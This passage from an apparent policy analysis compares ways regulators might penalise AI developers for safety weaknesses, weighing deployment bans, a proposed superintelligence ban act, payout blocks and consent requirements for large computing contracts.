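A deployment ban stops a dangerous model from running, which capital and payout rules do not. It is also a severe penalty because the developer loses revenue. Withdrawing Claude for 91 days would cost Anthropic about $20 billion at October's rate. But a ban cuts off hospitals, programmers and everyone else who relies on the model, so officials may hesitate to use it until the danger is obvious. A ban also does not apply to models that the developer runs only internally, unless the law covers development too.

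The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go further. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had enough staff and had written safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Its supporters would have little need for payout limits, because a company barred from training a model cannot take dangerous shortcuts to build it.

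A payout block is most useful when a weakness is too serious for a small fine but does not justify shutting down a model. Officials might use it more readily than a ban because no customer would lose a service. It would work against Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, but not yet against Anthropic or OpenAI.

For those two companies, the same safety finding could instead trigger a requirement to get the under secretary's consent before signing any large new computing contract while a serious weakness remained. Anthropic's purchase commitments grew by about $259 billion in nine months, so its managers would notice such a rule immediately. The rule would also slow the company's expansion, whereas a payout restriction risks funding more of it.
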